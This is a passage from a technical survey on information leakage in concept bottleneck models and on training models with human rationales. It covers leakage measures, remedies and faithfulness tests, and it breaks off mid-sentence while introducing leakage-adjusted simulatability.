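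Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. A model has task leakage when a concept score Ĉ contains more information about the answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C; Y) \;>\; I(C; Y).$$

In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. A model has inter-concept leakage when its scores for two different concepts reveal more about each other than the true labels do. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a scaled form of mutual information,

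$$N(A,B) \;=\; \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}},$$

where H is entropy, the total uncertainty in a variable. They compute N for the two scores and subtract its value for the two true labels. The comparison has to involve two different concepts, because no score can contain more information about a label than the label itself does.

A list of concepts is complete for a task if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known (I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0). The list in the example is as incomplete as it could be. Parisini and colleagues describe a more realistic case where a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumor grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the recommendation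 for reasons unrelated to the grade.

### Leakage in trained models

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the bottleneck to a single concept to test whether it restricts anything. They trained knee x-ray models on each of the ten clinical concepts alone and compared them with an oracle that predicts the arthritis grade from that concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 for the oracle, 0.79 for the independent model and 0.75 for the sequential model, but 0.44 for the joint model, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. Results for the other nine were similar, with joint errors between 0.45 and 0.50. Arthritis severity is a single number, so one continuous score can encode it.

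These joint models used λ = 1, the setting Koh and colleagues had chosen for x-rays, so the leakage did not come from an unusually weak concept loss. But a one-concept list is very incomplete. The oracle's error was only 0.16 when it had the true values of all ten concepts, so leakage could reduce the error much less. This may be why the full joint x-ray model still improved when Koh and colleagues corrected its predicted concepts.

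Leakage can also occur when the task loss isn't used to train the encoder. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model sequentially to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. A predictor that used only the true concept labels could do no better than 50% accuracy, but theirs reached 69%. A digit's score for "is a four" depends on how much it looks like a four, and the label predictor could use these scores because they vary across the other digits in a way that helps separate odd from even.

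Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a case where a necessary concept was missing. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true, but the model's concept list included only two of them. They scored models by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true values of the two listed facts reached 0.875, while the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75. This leakage also distorted the label predictor, which gave one of the listed facts more importance than it has in the real task, so an auditor who used the predictor to judge each concept's importance would overestimate that fact.

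In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes predicted every concept and label correctly. The models differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the experimenters replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concepts, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second model's accuracy fell 67 points short of what a predictor trained on the true concepts could reach. The second model is close to a trained version of the four-value example, and this could not be seen from its concept or label accuracy.

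### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the definition of task leakage into a score for each concept:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i \;=\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right).$$

The new score runs from 0 to 1, and the four-value example scores 1. Across eight dataset settings, the average score correlated with the accuracy models lost under full correction, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older leakage score, computed by training extra networks to predict one concept from another's representation, the coefficients ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new score was also near zero, as it should be, for models that pass only rounded concepts to the label predictor.

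Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the score adds about the answer when the true concept is already known. The two measures can differ. If an encoder predicts a concept poorly but adds other information about the answer, the loss and the gain can cancel in Parisini and colleagues' subtraction, whereas the conditional measure counts only the gain.

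A simpler test measures how well the least relevant concepts predict the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the least correlated concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the second does much better, the scores are leaking information. In a hypothetical example, a model identifies someone as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

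Parisini and colleagues used these measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it leveled off above zero, and at high values of λ the models learned the task poorly or leaked more. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a label predictor too simple for the true relationship between concepts and answer increased it in 7 of 9, because the encoder performed part of the predictor's computation. Choosing a simple label predictor for readability can therefore push the difficult part of the computation into the concept scores.

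All three measures need true concept labels, and they show how much information leaks but not what it is about. An auditor who finds high leakage for "bone spur" knows that the model's "bone spur" score also reflects something else, but still has to find out whether that is another sign of disease or the hospital's marker.

### Remedies and what they cost

Independent training removes the two routes described so far. The task loss can't shape the scores, and the label predictor isn't trained on the scores, so it can't learn to decode them. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest it may be the only one of the three methods that does what concept models are meant to do. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, which used the full list of 112 attributes, independent training raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list to 22, an independently trained model identified only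 47.6% of birds correctly.

Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. The rounded scores are called hard concepts, and in the four-value example they would reduce the model to guessing. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ran essentially this experiment on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when a model can use only those concepts.

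Hard concepts can leak information too, because many yes-or-no values can together describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of possible images, captured more about the data than they expected. They conclude that leakage may always be a problem when a black box predicts the concepts. They still recommend comparing hard and soft versions of a model. If the answer is much easier to predict from the soft scores, the list probably needs different concepts.

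Some designs include a separate component for information missing from the listed concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabeled unit to their model of three facts, hoping it would learn the missing one. It did so inconsistently and sometimes learned the listed facts as well. They also tried concept whitening, a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated. Information still leaked, partly because uncorrelated variables can contain a good deal of information about each other.

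Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez developed this approach further in 2022. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 model predicts hard concepts one after another, each depending on those before it, so that it can learn which concepts occur together. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the others to fit. A side channel, also made of hard values, carries whatever else the task needs. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) objects that a side channel recovers accuracy but reduces interpretability and the user's ability to correct the model.

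Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attack the cause more directly. The usual concept loss requires a representation Z to contain its concept, but nothing in it requires Z to leave anything else out. In the worst case Z could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. They add a penalty on

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

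the information that the representation of concept j contains about the input beyond the concept. In practice the penalty is a squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls every image that has the concept toward +3 and every image that lacks it toward −3, and added noise blurs small differences. Applied to the four-value example, it would push 0.9 and 0.7 together.

To test it, they left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much each model's representation reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. For each dataset, the table gives this leakage and then task accuracy, both in percent. The datasets are simple objects (MPI3D), everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) and the birds. The third row is Havasi and colleagues' design without the side channel.

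| Model | Simple objects | Photographs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Hard concepts in sequence | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Strong information penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The joint bottleneck leaked about as much as an ordinary network on birds and not much less on photographs. The leakage figures in the third row are about as high, but they overstate what reaches the label predictor because they describe the representation before rounding. That model's low accuracy on simple objects shows that rounding did restrict the predictor there. The penalty eliminated the leakage on simple objects and lowered accuracy to almost the same level, about as high as those concepts can support. On photographs it removed very little, and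 Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of the leakage is still difficult on highly varied images.

A weaker penalty gave a misleading result on a second set of artificial images, where the task was to name a shape. It cut measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with about 30% for models restricted to hard concepts, so information about the shape was evidently still leaking. The leakage measure covered only the attributes left off the concept list, floor color and wall color, and the model could encode the shape without encoding either. An auditor who measures leakage only for particular suspected attributes could miss other leaks in the same way.

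### The case for keeping some leakage

Every effective remedy costs accuracy when the list is incomplete, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga would keep some leakage and control where it goes. He splits each concept's representation into a part that a user overwrites when correcting it and a residual R that corrections leave alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residuals to contain everything the input says about the answer beyond the concepts:

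$$I(Y; R \mid C) \;\approx\; I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localization requires a concept's information about the answer to be in the part that the user overwrites. To encourage both sufficiency and localization, he adds a loss, L_int, which is the task loss after replacing every concept with its true value. He proves that, under idealized assumptions, minimizing L_int maximizes sufficiency. For localization, he only hypothesizes that networks tend to learn the simplest solution and that using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

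His main test used the bird task with 22 listed attributes and a side channel of 500 unlabeled units. Trained with L_int, this model identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for the independently trained model. It also improved as the experimenter supplied true concepts, whereas a model with such a large side channel did not improve without L_int. Leakage therefore does not always make a model impossible to correct, but a leaky model can need special training before corrections help.

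Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models weigh their inputs. For each species, he took the five units with the largest weights in each label predictor. On average, the leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points. He takes this as evidence that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the strict one. But the comparison leaves out the other units, and five hundred small weights can add up to a large influence. Much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably came through them.

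In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and four co-authors tested his two conditions and found them too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can do unlimited harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

As an example of their construction, let C and U be independent coin flips worth 0 or 1, and let the answer be Y = C + 10U. Only C is on the concept list, and the model gets C wrong 1% of the time. The side channel Z records whether the model's concept score differs from U, so the label predictor can compute U from Z and the concept score.

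Suppose both coins are 1, so the answer is 11, but the model scores the concept as 0. Since 0 differs from U, Z is 1. The predictor computes U as 1 and answers 10, which is off by one. A user then corrects the concept to 1 but leaves Z unchanged. The predictor combines the corrected concept with the old Z, computes U as 0, and answers 1, which is off by ten. Over all cases, full correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make this increase arbitrarily large.

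The theorem leaves one gap, because sufficiency in the construction is only approximate, falling short by about 0.08 bits out of one. Espinosa Zarlenga also wrote that no property of the representations alone could guarantee good corrections, since the label predictor has to respond to them properly. The predictor in this construction was not trained on corrected concepts. The experiments are therefore a fairer test of his proposal.

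Verghese and colleagues trained side-channel models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the task loss by 0.0198 on average without L_int, but lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int, as intended. Even with L_int, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction in 91.2% of the orders. This matters because most users will stop before they have checked all 50 concepts. The rises were generally slight, with an average worst case of 0.0054, and the 91.2% includes orders with even the smallest rise.

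They then added a further penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. This cut the average worst rise to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any rise to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. L_int did make the concept scores less accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.141 without it, 0.156 with it, and 0.146 with both penalties. Harm also increased as the listed concepts explained less of the task, which is the situation that the defense of leakage was meant to cover.

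### Causes missing from the list

With repairs, Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal passes this test as a way to build accurate models that experts can correct, but it does not help an auditor find a cause that nobody listed. Suppose the hospital marker on a knee x-ray predicts the recorded grade even after the clinical concepts are known. The marker's information is then part of I(Y;X|C), which the sufficiency condition requires the residual to keep. L_int does not distinguish a missing clinical sign from a shortcut, because both reduce the task loss.

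Tests that correct the listed concepts don't find the marker either. They hold the side channel fixed and check whether the answer improves, so a model can pass while the marker influences every answer. Parisini and colleagues describe intervention performance as a one-sided test for ordinary bottleneck models, since a bad result proves leakage but a good one doesn't rule it out.

For concept embedding models, correcting concepts and checking whether accuracy rises can be a misleading test. These models represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and their training includes corrections to these concepts. A correction selects the vector that matches the truth. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the matching vectors contained more information about the answer than the others did. Accuracy could therefore rise after a correction because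 of this extra information, regardless of what the concept itself contributes. The researchers also cite an earlier result in which such models identified birds about equally well after developers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

An explicit side channel is easier to test than leakage hidden in the concept scores, because the auditor can replace the channel with a constant and count how many answers change. This count roughly measures how much the listed concepts leave unexplained. Some answers will change only because the label predictor never saw such inputs in training. The count also doesn't identify the cause, so in the x-ray model the auditor would still have to compare the images whose grades changed and work out what they had in common.

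A strict bottleneck would keep the marker out of any side channel, but the encoder might still use it to predict the concepts. If the hospital with the marker treats the worst cases, its patients also have more bone spurs, so the marker helps predict "bone spur". Margeloiu and colleagues found signs that models trained on bird images also predict concepts from other features. They made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a score. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg color missed the legs. They saw this with both independent and joint training.

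They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models. The labels could also be responsible. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that the bird dataset gives every bird of a species the same concepts, including ones that aren't visible in the photograph. A model trained on such labels can do well by recognizing the species from any part of the bird and inferring the attributes from the species. Labeling only what each image shows would remove this incentive, but not the one created by the hospital marker.

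Koh and colleagues gave their models a known shortcut by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, in the training images. They switched the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each got 48.2% wrong. The bottleneck helped because each attribute appeared in several species and so against several backgrounds. But the bottleneck models also got about 7% of attributes wrong, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Some of the increase probably came from encoders that had learned to use the background, though the pasted images may also be harder. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen a wrong wing color or beak shape but could not have traced the mistake to the background from those scores.

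## Teaching models to give human reasons

A developer can ask the people who label the training data to give a reason for each label, instead of writing one list of concepts for the whole task. Annotators might mark the words that show a reviewer liked a film, or write a sentence about why two statements contradict each other. Researchers hoped that training on these reasons would make models more accurate and lead them to explain their answers in terms people recognize. This training adds a loss that can act on the model's sensitivity to its input, the words it selects or the text it writes. How much the explanations reveal about the model depends largely on which of these the loss acts on.

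### Three losses

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized a network for relying on parts of the input that people had marked as irrelevant. They measured reliance by the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, their loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 .$$

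The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, summed over training examples n and classes k. In the second term, A is 1 if a person marked input value d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

One experiment used handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. Penalizing the gradient on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on normal digits.

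Ross and colleagues state that this depends on the explanation faithfully describing the model's behavior. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the square were always either black (0) or white (1), and a unit in the network switched on as the shade rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Its output would distinguish black from white perfectly, but the gradient would be zero at both shades in the training data, so there would be no penalty. Later tests were less favorable to such methods. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, such training improved the explanations much more than it reduced reliance on the shortcut.

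The penalty also requires someone to know about the shortcut. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalizing each for sensitivity to the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, and let an expert choose among them. On the digits, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy without any annotation, though the last networks in the series sometimes relied on the squares again. This method is closer to an audit because an expert who compares several accurate models can notice a cause that nobody had listed.

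In the beer-review model of Lei and colleagues, the predictor (their "encoder") reads only the words that a selector (their "generator") keeps. With z equal to 1 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one, the two parts together minimize the expected value of

$$\big\|\text{enc}(z,x) - y\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| ,$$

where enc(z, x) is the predicted rating, y is the true one, and the other terms are the penalties on length and breaks. Training tries out sampled selections and makes the ones with a lower cost more likely. It therefore rewards any selection that helps the predictor, for whatever reason it helps. Later versions bring in human rationales by replacing the length penalty with a penalty for disagreeing with the words that annotators marked.

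Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected written reasons for a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For an adult who "holds a stick" and an adult walking away "empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and the annotator wrote that holding a stick implies using one's hands. The loss is

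$$\alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where the second part measures how improbable the network finds the annotator's words. The network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. It labeled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. But when Camburu and colleagues read its explanations for 80 correctly labeled pairs, they judged only about 35% correct. The network could usually find the right label without being able to give a right reason for it.

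### How a selector can encode the answer

In a model like the one for beer reviews, the selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the answer itself and encode it in the text it selects. Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop. The selector could keep only a comma when the review is positive and only a full stop when it is negative, and the predictor, trained alongside it, would learn what each mark means. For "It poured flat, with no head. The color reminded me of dishwater.", the selector would keep only the first full stop as the rationale, and the predictor would correctly label the review negative.

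Nothing in the objective discourages this. The phrase "reminded me of dishwater" would also lead to the right rating and has the same number of breaks, but it uses four words and the code uses only one, so the code has the lower total loss. The rationale is also faithful by the usual standard for such models, because it contains everything the predictor read.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this degeneration. They argue that any selector and predictor trained to cooperate may end up this way if the selector is capable of guessing the answer. Their remedy looks at the words left out, which in the example are nearly the whole review and would reveal the rating to anyone. They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and they penalize the selector by

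$$\max\big(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0\big),$$

where L_p is the predictor's loss on the selected words and L_c is the third network's loss on the rest. The penalty vanishes once the unselected words are worse for prediction by at least the margin h.

They tested this on sentences about a beer's appearance, selecting about eight words from each review. The table shows how often a network correctly predicted the sentiment from the selected words and from the rest.

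| Selection method | Words kept | Words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector given a predicted label, with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the last two rows, a classifier first reads the whole review, and the selector receives its answer as an extra input. This raised accuracy almost to the 87.1% of a network that reads everything. But the words left out then predicted the sentiment better than those left out by random selection, so the selector was evidently signalling the answer through its choice of words and leaving out the evidence. The third network corrected much of this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The words left out were still informative, perhaps because eight words can't hold all the evidence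 in a review that repeats its verdict. The third network also doesn't stop a predictor from reading a code in a selection that happens to include the evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of such codes in models that nobody had designed to use them. They discarded the words of each rationale and kept only the pattern of selected and unselected positions. A new network given only this pattern predicted the decisions of a model like that of Lei and colleagues on movie reviews 69.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counts of features such as commas, dashes and capital letters also predicted the decisions better when taken from the selected text (57.8%) than from the full text (51.2%). They note that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses these signals. The positions could be informative without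 serving as a code, for instance if unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict at the end.

A selector can also mislead by selecting sensible words. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which would give the same answer. An auditor might be suspicious of a highlighted full stop, but "disappointed" looks like a good reason. Training on human rationales makes this failure more likely, because annotators would mark "disappointed" and not "Iran".

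Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model predicts from the full text and a selector then picks words as evidence for that decision. A final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The highlighted words are then presented only as support for the decision, which leaves open what else contributed to it.

### Training the selector and predictor separately

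A more direct way to prevent a shared code is to finish the selection before the predictor starts learning. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, do this with a method called FRESH. They train a support model on full texts, then use its attention weights or gradients to score how important each word was to it. They extract either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and train a separate predictor on these extracts alone.

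On movie reviews, FRESH's predictor scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect, after reading 30% of the text. A model that read everything scored 0.95, and the best version of the jointly trained method scored 0.87. The gap between FRESH and the full-text model was larger on single sentences from reviews, where they scored 0.81 and 0.90. People who read the continuous extracts from full reviews identified the sentiment 92% of the time, but they also managed 84% with randomly chosen passages of the same length. A reader's ability to answer from a passage is therefore weak evidence that the method chose it well.

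Jain and colleagues guarantee only that the predictor used nothing outside the extract. They acknowledge that they can't readily say why the method picked that passage or how the predictor used it. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot. If the extraction step keeps only the complaint, the predictor will almost certainly answer "negative". That answer then depends largely on what was extracted, which in turn depends on the support model, which read the whole review, and on importance scores that may not be faithful to that model.

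Jacovi and Goldberg included FRESH in their test. The table gives the percentage of decisions that a network could predict from the pattern of selected positions alone.

| Task | Guessing | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from movie reviews | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Full movie reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Results of medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
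| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |

Separate training made the pattern less informative on four of the five tasks but didn't reduce it to chance. The two parts of FRESH can't develop a shared code during training, but the support model's prediction of the answer can still affect which words score highly, and the predictor can learn from that. Concept bottleneck models trained sequentially leak information in a similar way.

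Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, partly answer the question of why a passage was chosen by using one network for both jobs. It answers from each sentence of a document separately, and once from no sentence at all, and keeps its most confident answer. The training loss for a document is

$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}},$$

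where ℓ_i is the loss for the answer from sentence i, c_i is the confidence in that answer, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most confident sentence. The network learns to be confident where its answers are right. Because the basic version never reads two sentences together, it can't decide from one sentence and display another. The reason for each choice is also clear, since the chosen sentence gave the most confident answer. This doesn't help within a sentence. If "Iran" and "disappointed" occur together, the highlight will include both without showing which one mattered.

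On FEVER, a task of checking claims against Wikipedia articles, this model was about as accurate as an ordinary network (90.1% and 90.2%). On movie reviews it scored 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for the ordinary network, partly because a review usually contains evidence for both verdicts. Its result on MultiRC, a reading test, is more interesting to an auditor. The task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true, and the annotated evidence always spans several sentences. A model that could use only one sentence scored 66.8%, and an ordinary network scored 67.7%. Ordinary networks may therefore get much of their accuracy without combining sentences, which the task was designed to require.

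Glockner and colleagues believe that rationales learned without human supervision are more trustworthy, because the network selects them only if they are useful for the task. When they added supervision, the share of FEVER claims with both the right label and the right evidence rose from 72.2% to 83.9%, while accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.7%. By their own argument, the evidence selected under supervision is harder to interpret, because the network is now also trained to match human rationales.

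### What human rationales do for accuracy

Results on MultiRC also show how difficult it is to use human reasons to improve accuracy. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) started with an ordinary network that scored 68.1%. Its accuracy rose to about 74% when they showed it only the sentences annotators had marked, so the rationales evidently contained useful information. But a model trained to select the marked words scored 67.0%, slightly below the 67.2% of a model that learned its selections without human rationales. Yet agreement with the annotators more than doubled, from 22.2 to 46.5 on a 100-point scale.

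They found that removing about 40% of the marked words canceled the benefit of reading only the rationale, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A loss that treats every word equally ignores this difference, so the selector that best matches the annotators may not be the one that helps the predictor most. The human rationales also varied in quality. For about a quarter of the examples, the network answered wrongly when it saw only the rationale, although it could answer some of these correctly from the full text.

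Their best model penalized missing words more heavily, selected whole sentences and let the predictor see the full text, with tags marking the selected words. It scored 71.2%, three points more than the ordinary network. On FEVER, the best model gained about one point, and on e-SNLI the gain of 0.4 points was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues write that a predictor that can read the full text offers only "a weak guarantee" that it uses the highlighted words. The best model's highlights are therefore less informative for oversight than those of a model whose predictor sees only the selected words.

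Human rationales can also encode the answer. The e-SNLI instructions let annotators highlight words only in the second sentence for neutral pairs, but required them to highlight words in both sentences for contradictions. After some training on the highlighted words, a network could predict the labels from them with nearly 100% accuracy, and Carton and colleagues think such leakage is probably the reason. A selector that copied these annotators perfectly would convey the label by where it highlights, much as the comma and full stop do.

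More recent work has weakened the expectation that human reasons generally improve accuracy. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models to direct their attention to annotated words, on 14 versions of six tasks. Depending on the model, this improved average performance on six to eight of the 14. Most of BERT's improvements were consistent across repeated runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were. The clearest benefit was in recognizing arguments about topics absent from the training data, where BERT's score rose by a factor of 1.14.

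### Plausible reasons that are less faithful

Human readers prefer explanations from models trained on human rationales. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two versions of a movie-review classifier, one of which learned from annotators which sentences to weight most. For 166 reviews that both versions classified correctly, they showed people the top three sentences from each and asked which set better supported the classification. The judges preferred the version trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and the other for 20%, and rated the two equal for the rest.

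This measures plausibility, since the judges knew nothing about how either model worked. On the few reviews that both models got wrong, the version trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences supporting its wrong answer, while the other more often highlighted sentences pointing to the correct one. This suggests a possible risk, because highlights that cast doubt on a wrong answer would be more useful to an overseer looking for errors. Strout and colleagues don't consider the evidence conclusive, though, and it comes from only about nine reviews if the published accuracies are those of the two models compared.

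Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a highlight r by editing the input x and watching the model's confidence in its answer ŷ:

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r).$$

A good highlight has a small sufficiency gap, meaning that the selected words alone nearly preserve the model's confidence in its prediction. It also has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing those words lowers that confidence sharply. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied these tests to human highlights. They often did poorly, and on five of six datasets they had a larger sufficiency gap for a strong language model than for simple classifiers. The scores also depended on the models' default predictions. One network classified comments as harmless by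 default, so an empty highlight for "makes sense. have a good one." was almost perfectly sufficient. A selector that matches human highlights exactly may therefore misrepresent the model it is meant to explain, and training it on those highlights rewards the match.

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained for both qualities by adding terms for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and agreement with human highlights to the usual loss for wrong answers. They trained on e-SNLI and also tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that mislead models relying on superficial cues such as shared words.

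| Measure | Task loss only | With explanation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human highlights (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Sufficiency gap on e-SNLI | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Sufficiency gap on HANS | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy on e-SNLI | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on HANS | 67.1% | 66.1% |

The highlights improved greatly by both standards, but the model did no better on examples designed to expose shortcuts. The sufficiency gaps shrank partly because the training loss included the same measure.

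When this model's answer was wrong, its highlights were still fairly plausible, but the model depended on them less. Agreement with human highlights fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while the sufficiency gap more than tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also varied the share of training examples with human highlights from 0.1% to 100%. Half the annotations produced about the same plausibility as all of them, while faithfulness showed no clear relationship to the amount. The researchers suggest that faithfulness depends on the model's own features, which human highlights don't describe.

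Kamp and colleagues ran experiments that raise doubts about sufficiency itself. They expected a small gap to indicate an informative rationale, and so to go with correct predictions. But among the most extreme examples, the models generally did better where the gap was largest. This may be partly arithmetic, because the experiments measured the probability of the correct label, which can fall a long way only if it starts high. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mostly captures how the surrounding words interact with the rationale, and captures little about how informative the rationale is in absolute terms. The comma-and-full-stop code shows a different weakness, since its rationales would be perfectly sufficient for the predictor trained to read them.

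### Reasons in free text

A written reason can state a relationship between facts, which a highlight can't do. Camburu and colleagues also argued that a correct explanation is harder to produce by a shortcut than a correct label. They trained a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair, so it couldn't know how the two sentences were related. On 100 test pairs, it gave 66 correct labels but only about seven correct explanations. The argument was reasonable for the small networks of 2018, but current language models can write a good reason for an answer they reached in another way, so a correct explanation is no longer much evidence against a shortcut.

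In another design by Camburu and colleagues, one network wrote an explanation and a second predicted the label from that text alone. The best version lost about two points of accuracy, scoring 81.7%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64%. Camburu and colleagues argued that this justified more trust that correct labels came from the right reasons. But the design has the same weakness as a selector and predictor, because the wording of an explanation can reveal the label. For example, annotators often wrote "Just because... doesn't mean..." for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues had annotators rewrite the worst of these templates, but a network could still predict the label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time. The first network could therefore choose a label by a shortcut and convey it through the form of a sentence.

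Hase and colleagues (2020) developed a measure to correct for this, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, tries to predict the model's answer ŷ, whether or not that answer is right. An explanation e leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The measure takes the benefit of adding the explanation to the input x separately for explanations that leak (k = 1) and those that don't (k = 0), and averages the two:

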